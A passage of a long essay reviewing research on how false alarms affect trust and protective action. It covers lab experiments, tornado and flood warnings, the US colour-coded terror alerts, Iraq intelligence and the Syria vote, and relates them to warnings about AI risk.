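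Wrong forecasts also discouraged students from following advice more when they saw only recommendations. Bolton and Katok estimate that each earlier error lowered the odds of a student following advice to depart from the usual choice by about 9%, compared with about 5% when the student saw a probability. Not all of these errors were false alarms, because they included losses that occurred after the forecast had favoured taking the risk. Students also got better at the game with practice, which offset the effect of the errors, so they became no less likely to follow such advice over the 100 rounds.

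One explanation is that a flat recommendation sounds certain, so it seems more mistaken when nothing happens. But telling students how the advice was worked out helped less than giving them a number. In a follow-up with 118 students, Bolton and Katok explained that the advice compared the cost of protection with the expected loss. This slightly weakened the cry-wolf effect but did not significantly increase the share of students who followed the advice.

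The online experiment by Hembach-Stunden and colleagues supports the same conclusion. People who had seen false alarms still offered more when the forecast probability was higher, and their offers rose as steeply as those of people who had seen accurate forecasts. The probability in the last forecast affected offers more than the history of errors did. A source with a poor record may therefore still be able to persuade people that one danger is more likely than another.

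The evidence is less encouraging for unlikely disasters. In earlier experiments with the road-salting game, LeClerc found that when the chance of freezing was about 17% to 23%, and salting was still worthwhile, people who saw the probability salted less often than people who saw only a temperature. Similarly, Bolton and Katok found that in rounds where protection cost 25 tokens and was worth buying, students bought it 87% of the time on a flat recommendation but 78% of the time when they saw the probability alone.

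Stating a probability seems to help when it is high, but a low probability seems to reassure people even when the stakes justify acting. Someone who warns of a 10% chance of AI catastrophe may therefore protect their credibility but prompt less action than someone who simply says that a catastrophe is coming. LeClerc also tested expressing a small risk as relative odds, by telling people how many times more likely than usual an extremely cold night was. On ordinary nights, people who saw relative odds made worse decisions than people who saw probabilities. LeClerc also cited medical research in which relative odds made people too cautious.

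### Selfish acts and lies

In the experiments so far, the source had nothing to gain from a false alarm. Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006), in *Promises and lies*, studied trust in a partner who gained from misleading people, though through promises rather than warnings. Their 262 participants, nearly all aged 19 to 22, played a seven-round investment game. In each round, a participant could keep $6 or pass it to a partner, in which case it tripled to $18 and the partner decided how much to give back.

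The researchers controlled how much the partner returned, and every participant received nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in each later round. Before the first two rounds, half the participants also received notes in which the partner falsely promised to return $12. Before the third round, some participants received a promise of better behaviour, an apology or both.

Among participants who received no promise or apology, trust largely recovered if the partner had been selfish but had not lied. If the partner had also lied, the estimated chance that a participant would pass the money in the sixth round was 36 percentage points lower. A promise of better behaviour raised that chance in the third round by 58 points if the partner had not lied, but by only about 7 points if the partner had. The apology had no significant effect in either case. It included no explanation or offer to repay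 the money, and Schweitzer and colleagues thought a fuller apology might have worked.

The experiment does not establish the researchers' conclusion that trust damaged by deception never fully recovers. Participants saw only four rounds of good behaviour before their last decision, and the researchers estimated the permanent loss, 37 points, by extending the trend beyond the end of the game. The estimate also has a wide margin of error because the groups compared had only about 30 people each. But the loss was still there after several rounds of good behaviour, which is a longer test than most experiments on trust provide.

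The partner took all the money in both groups, so everyone had reason to think the partner selfish. The groups differed in whether the partner had lied, so the result does not show that selfish motives do more harm than honest mistakes. Applied to safety alarms, it suggests that people may forgive a company or a government more easily for openly pursuing its own interests than for disguising those interests as safety. If so, using safety as a pretext would do more lasting harm than ordinary lobbying.

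The lies also increased the share of participants who passed the money in the second round. The deceptive partner earned more in the first two rounds but less afterwards. A source that cared only about the next contract or election might accept that trade.

Another experiment, which Schweitzer and colleagues describe, comes closer to comparing a mistake with a bad motive. Kim, Ferrin, Cooper and Dirks (2004) showed people a video of a job candidate accused of filing an incorrect tax return in her last job. When she was accused of incompetence, viewers trusted her more if she apologised than if she denied it, but when she was accused of dishonesty, they trusted her more if she denied it. A forecaster who made an honest mistake can therefore gain trust by admitting it. Someone accused of raising an alarm for profit has a reason to deny it whether or not it is true, so listeners should not learn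 much from the denial.

Deception doesn't always reduce trust. Across the four studies in *Prosocial Lies* (2014), people became more willing to pass money to someone who had told a lie to benefit another person. In the first two studies, this held whether participants experienced the lie themselves or only observed it. The finding suggests people might forgive a forecaster who exaggerated a flood to get them out of their homes. But willingness to pass money measures whether people think someone means well, and they could think well of that forecaster and still discount the next forecast.

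### From the laboratory to warnings about AI

None of these experiments gave the source of a false alarm anything to gain from raising it, so they test the trust, belief and action links but not whether people come to see an alarm as a means to the source's own ends. The evidence on belief is the thinnest, because researchers mostly measured trust and behaviour, from which the perceived chance of danger has to be inferred.

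The experiments also gave participants plenty of feedback. LeClerc and Joslyn's road managers went through 18 freezing nights, and Bolton and Katok's students learned after every round whether a loss had occurred. Without such feedback, people have to judge a warning about AI more by what they think of its source, so a suspected motive could matter more than it would in a forecasting game.

Hembach-Stunden and colleagues' experiment was also short, and its stakes were low. Participants took 14 minutes on average and earned about £5, so the cry-wolf effect persisted over ten seasons that lasted only a few minutes in total. Warnings about AI may be years apart. In that time, people could forget a false alarm, or critics could repeat it until it was better known than when it happened.

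The sources in these experiments were computers or anonymous partners, whereas people already have opinions about presidents and technology companies. Schweitzer and colleagues expected a betrayal to do more damage in an established relationship than between strangers. They also acknowledged that their design made trust more likely to recover, because participants learned what the partner would have returned even when they kept their money.

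## Field studies of warnings given in good faith

Tornado warnings in the United States give researchers their best chance to look for a cry-wolf effect outside the laboratory, because the National Weather Service issues them often and records whether a tornado followed. It counts a warning as a false alarm if no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in force. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) report in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* that 74% of tornado warnings over five years were false alarms by this definition.

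### Tornado deaths and injuries

If false alarms make people slower to take shelter, tornadoes should do more harm where false alarms have been common. Simmons and Sutter (2009) tested this in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, using data on US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. They found that expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher, and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher, where the local false alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher.

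*The Economic and Societal Impacts of Tornadoes*, a set of slides by Simmons from about 2010, explains the model. Only 1,288 of the 50,445 tornadoes between 1950 and 2007 killed anyone, so an ordinary regression would fit the data badly. For deaths, the economists used a Poisson regression, which is designed for counts with many zeros. In it, each factor raises or lowers the expected count by a percentage. Injuries varied too widely for that model, so they used the more flexible negative binomial model. Both models allowed for the tornado's strength, path and timing, the population and economy of the counties it hit, and whether and how early the Weather Service had warned of it. The slides give smaller estimates than the paper, 10% more deaths and 9% more injuries, but the increase was statistically significant under all six definitions of the local ratio they tried.

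These results test the action link only indirectly, because nobody observed whether the victims had ignored a warning. Storms may be harder to read on radar in some areas, which could lead forecasters there to issue both more false alarms and vaguer warnings of real tornadoes. Even if the results are taken at face value, false alarms matter less than housing. In the same slides, a one-standard-deviation increase in mobile homes' share of housing raises deaths by 36%.

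The Weather Service could issue fewer false alarms by waiting for stronger evidence, but people would then have less time to take shelter. Simmons and Sutter found that the two effects on casualties roughly cancelled out, so the agency could not expect to save lives this way. It has since moved towards fewer warnings anyway. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, forecasters adopted "a higher threshold for warning", and Simmons saw merit in reducing false alarms.

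### What residents notice and what they do

Trainor and colleagues telephoned 804 people after 17 severe storms or tornado warnings between 2008 and 2010, each time within about a month, and asked what they had done and how common false alarms were in their area. On a scale from 1 (never) to 10, 65% chose 1 or 2, although more than half of the warnings in most of these areas were false. After allowing for other factors, the researchers found that the share of a county's warnings that were false did not predict how common its residents thought false alarms were.

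The actual false alarm ratio predicted behaviour. When it was ten percentage points higher, the odds that someone took any protective action were about 18% lower, which would turn a 50% chance of acting into 45%. The perceived ratio made no significant difference. Trainor and colleagues considered this the first direct quantitative evidence that false alarms reduce protective action, but urged caution. Only 11% of the sampled phone numbers led to an interview, and with just 17 locations, a few unusual ones could have produced the pattern. Other factors also mattered more. For example, people without a family emergency plan had 54% lower odds of acting, about the same difference as that associated with a false alarm ratio 38 points higher.

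A larger study found no such effect. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, ran four online surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. Participants estimated their local false alarm ratio at 39% on average, but it was about 87% according to county records, and their estimates did not correlate with the actual ratios. The actual ratio did not predict whether people reported taking action, and those who perceived more false alarms were slightly more likely to report acting.

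The table expresses each estimate as the change in the odds of acting when the false alarm ratio is ten percentage points higher.

| Survey | Source of the ratio | Response | Change in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainor and colleagues | County records | Any protective action | 18% lower |
| Trainor and colleagues | County records | Taking shelter rather than doing nothing | 39% lower |
| Lim and colleagues | County records | Any physical action | 3% to 6% higher (not significant) |
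| Lim and colleagues | Residents' estimates | Any physical action | 8% higher |

Chance alone probably doesn't explain the disagreement. Within the margins of error of Lim and colleagues' results, the odds of acting could fall by about 6% at most, a third of Trainor and colleagues' main estimate. But Lim and colleagues' measure of the actual ratio was rough. Their participants' counties had received only about 13 tornado warnings each in five years, and for about 30% of participants, all of them were false alarms. A ratio calculated from so few warnings depends heavily on luck, which makes a real effect harder to detect. The survey also asked about action after either a warning or a *watch*, a less urgent notice that tornadoes are possible, but the ratio counted only warnings.

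The positive result for perceived false alarms probably does not mean that false alarms encourage people to take shelter. People who follow the weather closely may be more likely both to notice false alarms and to act on warnings, and people who took shelter unnecessarily have good reason to remember it. Participants who thought alerts were accurate were also more likely to have acted. Participants' ratings of accuracy were almost unrelated to their estimates of false alarms, so many may not have thought of a false alarm as an error.

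In *False Alarms and Missed Events*, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) focused on trust. They found that people who thought their warning system was inaccurate trusted the Weather Service less, and that people who trusted it less were less likely to say they would take shelter in an imagined emergency. An earlier version of the work, presented in 2013, used an online survey of 4,006 people in tornado-prone regions. Unlike the other two teams, Ripberger and colleagues concluded that residents' perceptions partly reflected the real record.

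These findings are consistent with both the trust link and the action link, but a survey taken at one time can't show which came first. Trainor and colleagues also found that people who trusted their local forecasters perceived fewer false alarms, and they noted that either could influence the other. Someone who already dislikes a forecaster may remember more mistakes. In their data, trust did not significantly predict what people did.

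### Hurricanes, floods and an earthquake prediction

Studies of other hazards have mostly found little or no cry-wolf effect. In 1996, officials ordered evacuations in North and South Carolina for Hurricane Bertha and again for Hurricane Fran. Both storms came ashore in North Carolina and missed most of South Carolina, so residents there had two apparent false alarms in one season. Dow and Cutter (1998) studied how those residents responded. *Public Perceptions of Flash Flood False Alarms* (Barnes, 2006) summarises their study as finding that the repeated orders did not put residents off evacuating. Residents treated an official order as only one of several reasons to leave, and expected to weigh their own circumstances and several sources of weather information next time.

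Barnes surveyed people living in or beside floodplains in Denver. Of the 419 who replied, 78% said they would prefer more warnings even if that meant more false alarms, and 77% said one or two false alarms or near misses would not make them less confident in later warnings. About a third of those aged 18 to 35 said their confidence would fall, compared with a tenth of those over 75.

Those answers are little help in judging how people respond to a long run of false alarms, because the question mentioned only one or two. The question about preferring more warnings began with a reminder that flash floods are difficult to predict, which gave people a reason to excuse the forecasters' mistakes before they answered. Only 16.5% of the households that received the survey returned it.

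Earthquake predictions are much rarer than storm warnings. Atwood and Major (1998) studied the aftermath of an earthquake prediction for the central United States that failed in 1990. Trainor and colleagues cite their paper as one of several arguing that false alarms have little effect on how people perceive or respond to later warnings.

Officials may overestimate the effect of false alarms. Barnes cites a 2004 study in which emergency managers reported that false alarms had not reduced their own confidence in warnings, but thought they would reduce the public's.

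### Two mistaken alarms

The clearest signs of a cry-wolf effect come from Carnation, Washington, where the warning system was faulty. The town lies below a dam that supplies water to Seattle, and a dam failure could send a 30-foot wave through it. In July 2020, a crew working on the system accidentally set off a siren and a recorded message telling residents that the dam had failed and they should leave immediately. Nautilus reports that the roads filled with cars, and one resident who turned back because of the traffic stood in her driveway expecting to die.

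Seven more false alarms followed over four years. The mayor, Jim Ribail, told Nautilus that when the siren sounded, he would drive to the evacuation site on higher ground and find that nobody else was coming. The resident who had expected to die said, "I just don't trust it anymore." She said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real, although she thought waiting was probably the wrong decision.

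An empty evacuation site does not show how many people responded to the alarm, since some may have gone elsewhere or quickly learned that it was false. Still, residents described a fall in trust, belief and action after repeated errors by a source that gained nothing from them. They had good reason to respond less, because the siren had never sounded for a real dam failure. But the director of the local senior centre said the false alarms had left it better prepared to evacuate.

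Hawaii's false missile alert in January 2018 was a single, very public error. The message told people to seek shelter and added "THIS IS NOT A DRILL". The correction came 38 minutes later. Many people looked for confirmation before deciding what to do, and some became suspicious because they heard no air raid sirens. In a later survey that Nautilus describes, at least one person said he could never trust the state's emergency agency again, while others said they would be more willing to take precautions after another missile alert.

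Officials in Hawaii quickly apologised and promised to hold those responsible to account, and some warned that such mistakes undermine later alerts. The risk communication specialists John Rainford and Joshua Greenberg, writing in Policy Options, agreed that credibility was at stake but urged the authorities to use the public's sudden interest to improve preparations for a real emergency. There has been no second missile alert to test whether lost trust or greater interest in preparing would prevail, so the only evidence from this case on the belief and action links is what people said they would do next time.

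### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from using *false alarm ratio* for both the Weather Service's record and what residents believe about that record. Trainor and colleagues point out that the agency doesn't tell the public when a warning was false, or why. A resident who hears a siren and sees only rain may conclude that the forecasters were wrong, or that a tornado passed a few miles away.

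Habit may explain how a ratio people can't estimate could affect what they do. Each time someone takes shelter and nothing happens, sheltering seems a little less worthwhile, even if they never count the warnings. The laboratory subjects who matched their responses to an alarm's reliability behaved in a similar way. Alternatively, counties with many false alarms may differ in some way that the researchers did not measure.

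Intentions also differ from behaviour, and the most reassuring results come from asking people how they would respond. Barnes cautioned that people may not do what they say they will. In Lim and colleagues' surveys, 58% said a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to future warnings and follow instructions. But 44% said it would make them more critical of future warnings, and 55% said they would look for more information before deciding whether to act. With a tornado minutes away, that search could use up the time needed to reach shelter. Among people explaining why they had done nothing during a past tornado alert, 868 cited an earlier experience that suggested they weren't in danger, while only 459 said they had not believed the alert was accurate.

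What people learn afterwards also matters. South Carolina's residents could follow both hurricanes for days and see them strike the neighbouring state, which was clear evidence that the danger was real. For a listener like the one in the worked example, that is closer to a correct warning than to a false alarm. Residents of Carnation learned each time that the equipment had failed, which explained the alarm but gave them no reason to rely on the equipment. Mackie's *False Alarms and Near Misses* also distinguishes a single false alarm from repeated ones, which fits the difference between Barnes's tolerant respondents and the people of Carnation.

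People may respond less to warnings without trusting the forecasters less. Suppose 60% of warnings are false in one county and 90% in another. A warning then means a 40% chance of a tornado in the warned area in the first county and a 10% chance in the second. A resident who knew these figures and fully trusted the forecasters would still have less reason to take shelter in the second county. None of the tornado studies separates this sensible adjustment from a loss of trust.

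Overall, the evidence suggests that a long record of false alarms can modestly reduce protective action, while one or two usually have little effect if people can see why they happened. The evidence for a larger effect comes mainly from the casualty figures and the data from Trainor and colleagues' 17 locations. Lim and colleagues, by contrast, advised forecasters to issue a tornado warning when they are unsure whether to do so.

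### Forecasters with nothing to gain

These studies examine honest mistakes, so they can't show how people respond when they suspect a pretext. A forecaster doesn't win a contract or an election by warning of a tornado, and residents have little reason to think otherwise. The residents are like the listener in the worked example who knows the source is honest and so keeps trusting it after a false alarm. People who are patient with weather forecasters could still respond much more harshly to a company or government that seems to benefit from its warnings.

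The nearest thing to evidence on motive is from Trainor and colleagues, who asked people what "false alarm" means. About 41% described a reasonable warning of something that then didn't happen, while 35% described a warning given without good cause. A few people in the second group mentioned lies. The second group was no less likely to have taken protective action than the first. But people were asked only for a definition, so their answers do not establish whether they thought their own forecasters were dishonest. The second group also included people who described honest mistakes by storm spotters.

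Lim and colleagues also asked how people felt when a tornado warning proved false. Participants reported much more relief and gratitude than during a warning, much less fear, and no significant change in anger or contempt. Gratitude makes sense when a forecaster has tried to protect someone and the storm has missed. Lim and colleagues did not ask participants how they would feel if the forecaster had invented the storm.

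## Security warnings: colour-coded terror alerts and intelligence on Iraq

Unlike a tornado forecaster, a president seeking re-election might gain votes from a false alarm. The US government published a colour-coded terrorism threat level from 2002 to 2011, and by August 2004 about 40% of Americans thought the government raised the level at least partly for political reasons. The history of these alerts can show how people responded to a source whose motives many of them suspected, which the weather studies cannot.

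### Five colours

In the months after the 11 September 2001 attacks, the US government issued several broad warnings, and many people complained that they were too general to use. Tom Ridge, who directed the White House Office of Homeland Security, promised a standard system. On 12 March 2002 he announced the Homeland Security Advisory System, which had five levels: green (low), blue (guarded), yellow (elevated), orange (high) and red (severe).

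The Congressional Research Service's *Homeland Security Advisory System* (2008) explains how officials set the level. The secretary of homeland security, a post that Ridge was the first to hold, decided in consultation with a council of cabinet members and security chiefs. They considered how credible the information was, whether other sources corroborated it, how specific and imminent the threat was, and how much harm an attack would do. But the presidential order that created the system did not define how much risk counted as "high". Only federal agencies had to follow the protective measures for each colour, which included closing public buildings at red.

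The level began at yellow and never went lower.

| Dates | Level and scope | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| 10–24 September 2002 | Orange, whole country | Questioning of a senior al-Qaeda operative |
| 7–27 February 2003 | Orange, whole country | Intelligence about attacks on hotels, apartment buildings and similar places |
| 17 March–16 April 2003 | Orange, whole country | The invasion of Iraq |
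| 20–30 May 2003 | Orange, whole country | Bombings in Saudi Arabia and Morocco |
| 21 December 2003–9 January 2004 | Orange, whole country | More reports of threats around the holidays |
| 1 August–10 November 2004 | Orange, financial firms in New York, northern New Jersey and Washington | Specific intelligence about al-Qaeda's targets |
| 7 July–12 August 2005 | Orange, mass transit | Bombings in London |
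| From 10 August 2006 | Red for flights from the UK for three days, orange for other aviation | A plot to bomb flights from the UK |

Cities paid for much of the response to alerts. In a survey of 145 cities by the US Conference of Mayors, extra security during high alerts cost $70 million a week. Federal grants covered some police overtime, but only for certain recipients. Random car searches at Atlanta's airport cost the police and the airport $180,000 a month. Cities also worried about losing tourists. When Ridge advised Philadelphia's mayor to close a street near Independence Hall, the mayor refused out of concern for traffic and tourism.

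### Why an alert had to persuade

The political scientists Shapiro and Cohen (2007) argued in *Color Bind* that the system failed because it depended on trust but had no way to rebuild it. The federal government had no legal power to order states, cities or companies to protect themselves, so an alert worked only if it raised their estimate of the chance of an attack above the cost-loss threshold.

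The government could raise a city's estimate of that chance by sharing specific intelligence or by earning enough trust for people to act on the colour alone. In Shapiro and Cohen's model, trust consists of beliefs about how often the government would issue an alert before a real attack and how often it would issue one when no attack was coming. Bayes' rule turns these beliefs into a chance that an attack will happen somewhere. Each possible target then divides that chance by the number of places the alert covers.

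Suppose a mayor thinks there is a 1% chance of an attack somewhere in the country this month. The mayor also thinks the government would issue an alert before 80% of attacks and in 5% of months without an attack. After an alert, the mayor should put the chance of an attack at about 14%. If the mayor suspects that politics leads to extra alerts, and so raises the 5% to 20%, the chance is only about 4%. With 50 equally likely target cities, the risk to the mayor's own city is 0.28% if the mayor trusts the government and 0.08% if not. If the alert named just three cities, the risk to each would be 4.6% if the mayor trusts the government and 1.3% if not. In this example, a precise alert from a suspect government implies a higher risk to a named city than a vague alert from a trusted government.

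Shapiro and Cohen still thought relying on trust was better than publishing details. Details could expose sources, and terrorists could switch to places the alert had left out, where people would be less watchful.

But trust tends to wear away. Each alert that ends without an attack or an arrest makes people think false alerts are more common, even if a real attack was averted. Officials could announce that they had stopped a plot, but politicians have a reason to claim this whether or not it is true. The system's designers had assumed that people would trust the government from the start. They had also expected agencies and local officials to spend a year working out what they would do at each level, but those officials had more pressing work and never did. Once people suspected that the alerts were political, the government had no procedure it could point to in its defence. Journalists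 then took the alerts less seriously, which discredited them further.

This explains how suspicion could reduce protection, but it doesn't show that suspicion was the main cause. By the same calculation, nationwide alerts would have given most cities little reason to act even if everyone had trusted them.

### Evidence that politics influenced the alerts

In February 2003, officials gave the first public sign that they chose colours for reasons other than the threat. Shapiro and Cohen report that the administration lowered the level to yellow shortly before the invasion of Iraq so that it could raise it when the war began without going to red. An anonymous official said that a red alert would shut public buildings and could cause panic. Avoiding panic is a different motive from seeking votes, but people could no longer take yellow as a sign that the danger had fallen.

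Suspicion of electoral motives grew in 2004. On 26 May, Attorney General John Ashcroft announced that al-Qaeda was almost ready to attack the United States. Davis and Silver (2004) report in *The Threat of Terrorism, Presidential Approval, and the 2004 Election* that the threat level stayed at yellow, and that a joint statement by Ashcroft and Ridge two days later sounded less urgent. Nearly a month after that, the FBI had still not conducted the interviews it had said it would use to find the terrorists. These actions fit poorly with fear of an imminent attack, although rivalry between two departments could explain some of them.

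On 1 August, days after the Democratic convention nominated John Kerry, Ridge raised the level for financial firms in three areas. The intelligence was unusually specific, but Ridge also called it "the result of the president's leadership in the war against terror". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Did the Bush White House slant terror alerts to defeat John Kerry?* (2009), the White House had asked for the passage praising President Bush, and Ridge later said it had been wrong to include it. This is the best-documented case in the system's history of an alarm being used for political ends, though only its wording was clearly political and the danger may well have been real. The level came down on 10 November, eight days after the election. The stated reason was that the firms now had permanent protection.

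The best-known accusation comes from Ridge's memoir, *The Test of Our Times* (2009). Shortly before the election, Osama bin Laden released a videotape criticising Bush. At a meeting afterwards, according to the extract in The Christian Science Monitor's *Ridge* (2009), Ashcroft strongly urged raising the threat level and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld supported him. In a passage read to him on the radio programme The Takeaway, Ridge wrote that nobody in his department agreed and that he wondered, "is this about security or politics?" The level did not change.

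The Los Angeles Times' *Bush’s homeland security secretary speaks out on terror alerts* reported that Frances Townsend, Bush's domestic security adviser, denied that politics had ever played a role. Ridge himself soon retreated, saying in ABC News' *Ridge backpedals on pressure to raise terror alert level* that he was "not second-guessing my colleagues".

Ridge attended the meeting, but he was writing five years later and had a book to sell. He had made a similar complaint in May 2005, when he told USA Today that some officials had been "really aggressive" about raising the level on evidence that his department found weak. The earlier complaint makes it more likely that the pressure was real, but it is less useful for judging the motive, because weak evidence can also persuade someone who is sincerely afraid. The memoir records Ridge's suspicion, and the published extracts contain no remarks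 by Ashcroft or Rumsfeld about the election. If they were trying to manipulate the alert, they failed because the person who controlled the level refused to raise it.

Robb Willer, then a doctoral student in sociology at Cornell, studied whether terror warnings helped Bush. He compared 26 federal warnings with 131 Gallup polls taken between February 2001 and May 2004, according to a university press release that the blog A Technology Job Is No Excuse reposted as *Government terrorist warnings boost President Bush’s approval ratings, a Cornell sociologist finds* (2004). Willer found that Bush's approval rating rose by an average of 2.75 percentage points in the week after a warning, The Cornell Daily Sun reported in *Grad Finds Correlation, Between Warnings, Approval* (2004). Approval of Bush's handling of the economy, which has little to do with terrorism, also rose.

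Davis and Silver found no such gain. Their surveys, mostly in Michigan, were under way during six alerts or similar warnings, and they compared people interviewed up to the day of each warning with people interviewed in the six days after it. When they left out the alert that coincided with Bush's ultimatum to Saddam Hussein, warnings raised the share of people concerned about an attack by five points but did not change Bush's approval. His approval jumped after the ultimatum. Some of the effect Willer found may therefore have come from presidential actions taken at the same time as warnings, although Willer's analysis allowed for other major events. Davis and Silver could also have missed a gain of under three points because their samples were small.

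By spring 2004, frightening voters may not have been good strategy. In Davis and Silver's last Michigan survey, 29% of people who were very concerned about another attack approved of Bush, compared with 59% of those not concerned at all.

Even if Willer was right, a rise in approval shows only that officials had something to gain. Testing their motives would require checking whether they issued more warnings when Bush needed the support. Mabel Berezin, a Cornell sociologist, told The Cornell Daily Sun that this would be interesting to study.

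### How far people stopped responding

Polls from August 2004 support the link between suspected political motives and distrust. Besides the 40% who thought politics played a part in raising the alert level, Shapiro and Cohen cite a survey in which 38% of likely voters believed the government might use the alerts for political reasons. But each was a single poll in an election year, so neither can show that suspicion reduced anyone's trust, and many Democrats would have distrusted Bush anyway.

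Most people had never done much in response to an alert. In polls from around 2003, 73% of people knew the current level and 57% thought the system provided useful information, but only 9% had changed their daily routine. During the February 2003 alert, however, shoppers rushed to buy duct tape and plastic sheeting to seal their windows against a chemical attack.

Cities and states provide better evidence on the action link, because some responded strongly at first and then stopped. During the first orange alert, in September 2002, police in Phoenix worked twelve-hour shifts and Utah raised its own threat level, but neither repeated these measures in later alerts. New Jersey's leaders had threatened to close the state's borders in a red alert, but the state's 2004–05 progress report on security mentioned the colours only once, in passing.

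Much of this decline came before the election-year controversy. USA Today reported in July 2003 that cities were limiting their response to alerts. In December 2003 the Gilmore Commission, a panel that advised Congress on terrorism, described the system as "largely marginalized". Utah's officials said they had stopped responding because the alerts lacked specific information. In the commission's survey, 60% to 80% of state and local organisations wanted to know more about the type, place and time of a threat. At least until 2004, cost and vagueness probably reduced the response more than suspicion about the motives behind the alerts did.

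The last two warnings that Davis and Silver could measure, in May 2003 and May 2004, raised public concern especially sharply. They concluded that people did not yet think the government had "cried wolf". This is only weak evidence against the belief link, because the extra concern disappeared within a week, as it did after most of the earlier warnings, and the surveys they analysed ended before the disputed alert of August 2004.

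Five years later, a task force reviewed the system for Janet Napolitano, the new secretary of homeland security. It reported public indifference at best and "a disturbing lack of public confidence" at worst, according to Government Executive's *Task force proposes new three-level alert system* (2009). But the Homeland Security Advisory Council's *Summary of Teleconference Held on September 15, 2009* (2009) records that the task force thought the system had worked "reasonably well" for police, firefighters and other first responders. This is hard to reconcile with Shapiro and Cohen's statement that law enforcement "all but ignored" the system by late 2004.

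Neither group had measured the response systematically. Shapiro and Cohen relied heavily on interviews, many with officials who wanted to remain anonymous. The task force relied on expert witnesses and its members' own experience. One of its two chairs was Townsend, who had just denied that politics influenced the alerts.

No successful terrorist attack followed these alerts closely enough to test whether lost confidence in them would lead to deaths. The nearest case was a failed attempt to blow up an airliner as it approached Detroit in December 2009. Aviation had been on orange alert for more than three years by then, so the colour gave passengers no reason to be more alert that day than on any other. The system's history can show that officials and the public responded less to alerts, but not that anyone ignored a warning they should have believed.

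### Replacing the colours

Shapiro and Cohen proposed to rebuild confidence through fair procedure. They drew on psychological research showing that people who can't judge whether an authority is trustworthy are more willing to comply if they think it makes decisions fairly. Before any emergency, federal officials would negotiate a list of specific measures with states, cities and companies, such as escorting hazardous shipments or doubling the guards at an industrial plant, and agree how strong the intelligence had to be before the government could request each one. More disruptive measures would require stronger evidence, so a company asked to take one would know that the threat was serious without seeing any secrets.

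They suggested starting with the 46 most threatened urban areas and making participation a condition of federal grants. Regular negotiations would also let the two sides get to know each other and discover conflicting plans. One city, for instance, had planned to evacuate into a neighbouring state that intended to close its highways.

Such a scheme depends on officials keeping to the agreed standard. In September 2003, the Department of Homeland Security decided to raise the level only on credible, detailed evidence of an imminent attack. Yet after the London bombings in July 2005, it raised the level for mass transit while Secretary Michael Chertoff said there was no specific, credible information about an imminent attack in the United States. Shapiro and Cohen cite this as a reason for the loss of trust, but do not explain how their system would stop officials from doing the same. Their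 system would probably need someone outside the department who could see the intelligence and check that it met the standard.

The government chose to make alerts more specific. The task force had split evenly over whether to keep the colours, but agreed that alerts should cover only the places or industries under threat and tell people what to do. The National Terrorism Advisory System replaced the colours on 26 April 2011. The White House promised detailed alerts about specific or credible threats (*New National Terrorism Advisory System*, 2011). These have two levels, "elevated" and "imminent". Napolitano told reporters that the old system had "faded in utility, except for late-night comics" (The Washington Times, 2011).

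Officials have used the new system sparingly. Grossman (2015), in *The Problem of Warning*, found that the government had issued no alerts under it in its first four years. The Department of Homeland Security later added bulletins about general threats. Its *National Terrorism Advisory System Bulletin* (2025), which warned of a heightened threat during the conflict with Iran that June, was set to expire after three months. An expiry date at least prevents a warning from lasting for years by default, as the orange level for aviation did.

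On 1 March 2026, the second day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, HSToday's *Iran Strike Operation Epic Fury Underway* (2026) criticised the department for not issuing an alert. Outsiders can't tell whether officials had no specific threat to report or kept quiet to avoid looking political, as the honest adviser does in Morris's model.

### Iraq's missing weapons

Intelligence warnings about foreign governments, unlike the terror alerts, have been tested by a real event. The United States and Britain, which had been badly wrong about Iraq, warned that Russia would invade Ukraine, and in 2022 it did.

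In August 2002, Vice President Dick Cheney said there was no doubt that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction. The next month the British government published a dossier in which Prime Minister Tony Blair wrote that intelligence had established "beyond doubt" that Iraq was still producing chemical and biological weapons. In February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the American case to the UN Security Council. His description of mobile biological weapons laboratories came mainly from an Iraqi defector codenamed Curveball, who later admitted making it up. The invasion began in March. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country for the weapons, found no stockpiles and concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons in 1991.

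Much of this was honest error, since even some governments that opposed the war thought Iraq probably had such weapons. But officials also exaggerated the strength of the evidence. Britain's Butler Review found in 2004 that the dossier had put more weight on the intelligence than was justified and had left out warnings about its limits. It did not find that anyone had deliberately distorted the intelligence. That year, the US Senate's intelligence committee concluded that most of the main judgements in the key American assessment were overstated or unsupported.

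The evidence that the warning was a pretext is weaker. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, told Vanity Fair in 2003 that for bureaucratic reasons officials had "settled on the one issue that everyone could agree on", weapons of mass destruction. This shows that they had other reasons for war and chose to emphasise the weapons, but not that they disbelieved their own warning.

In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans who thought the Bush administration had deliberately misled them about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction rose from 31% in mid-2003 to 50% in April 2005. Because the warning was also false, we can't tell from later distrust whether the error or the suspected dishonesty did more damage.

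### The vote on Syria

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, outside Damascus. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee judged it highly likely that the Syrian government was responsible. Eight days later, Prime Minister David Cameron asked the House of Commons to support military action in principle, with another vote before British forces took part. Cameron published the committee's judgement and admitted that it was not certain. He also told MPs that the Iraq episode had "well and truly poisoned" public opinion. The government lost by 285 votes to 272.

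MPs cited Iraq throughout the debate, but not always because they doubted the intelligence. Some accepted that Syrian forces were probably responsible but thought air strikes would do no good or would draw Britain into a civil war. Others wanted to hear from UN inspectors first. The Labour opposition proposed its own conditions for action, including compelling evidence, but MPs also rejected that proposal.

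Someone could therefore believe the warning and still vote against acting on it, so the government's defeat does not show that disbelief was the reason. Distrust left over from Iraq could still have decided the outcome, since the motion would have passed if seven of its opponents had voted for it.

### Warnings of the invasion of Ukraine

From late 2021, American and British officials warned that Russia was preparing a large invasion of Ukraine and published unusually detailed intelligence to support the claim. In December, US officials told reporters that Russia's plans involved up to 175,000 troops. In January, they said Russia had sent operatives to stage an incident it could use as an excuse to invade. Britain named a former Ukrainian MP whom it said Moscow was considering as Ukraine's new leader.

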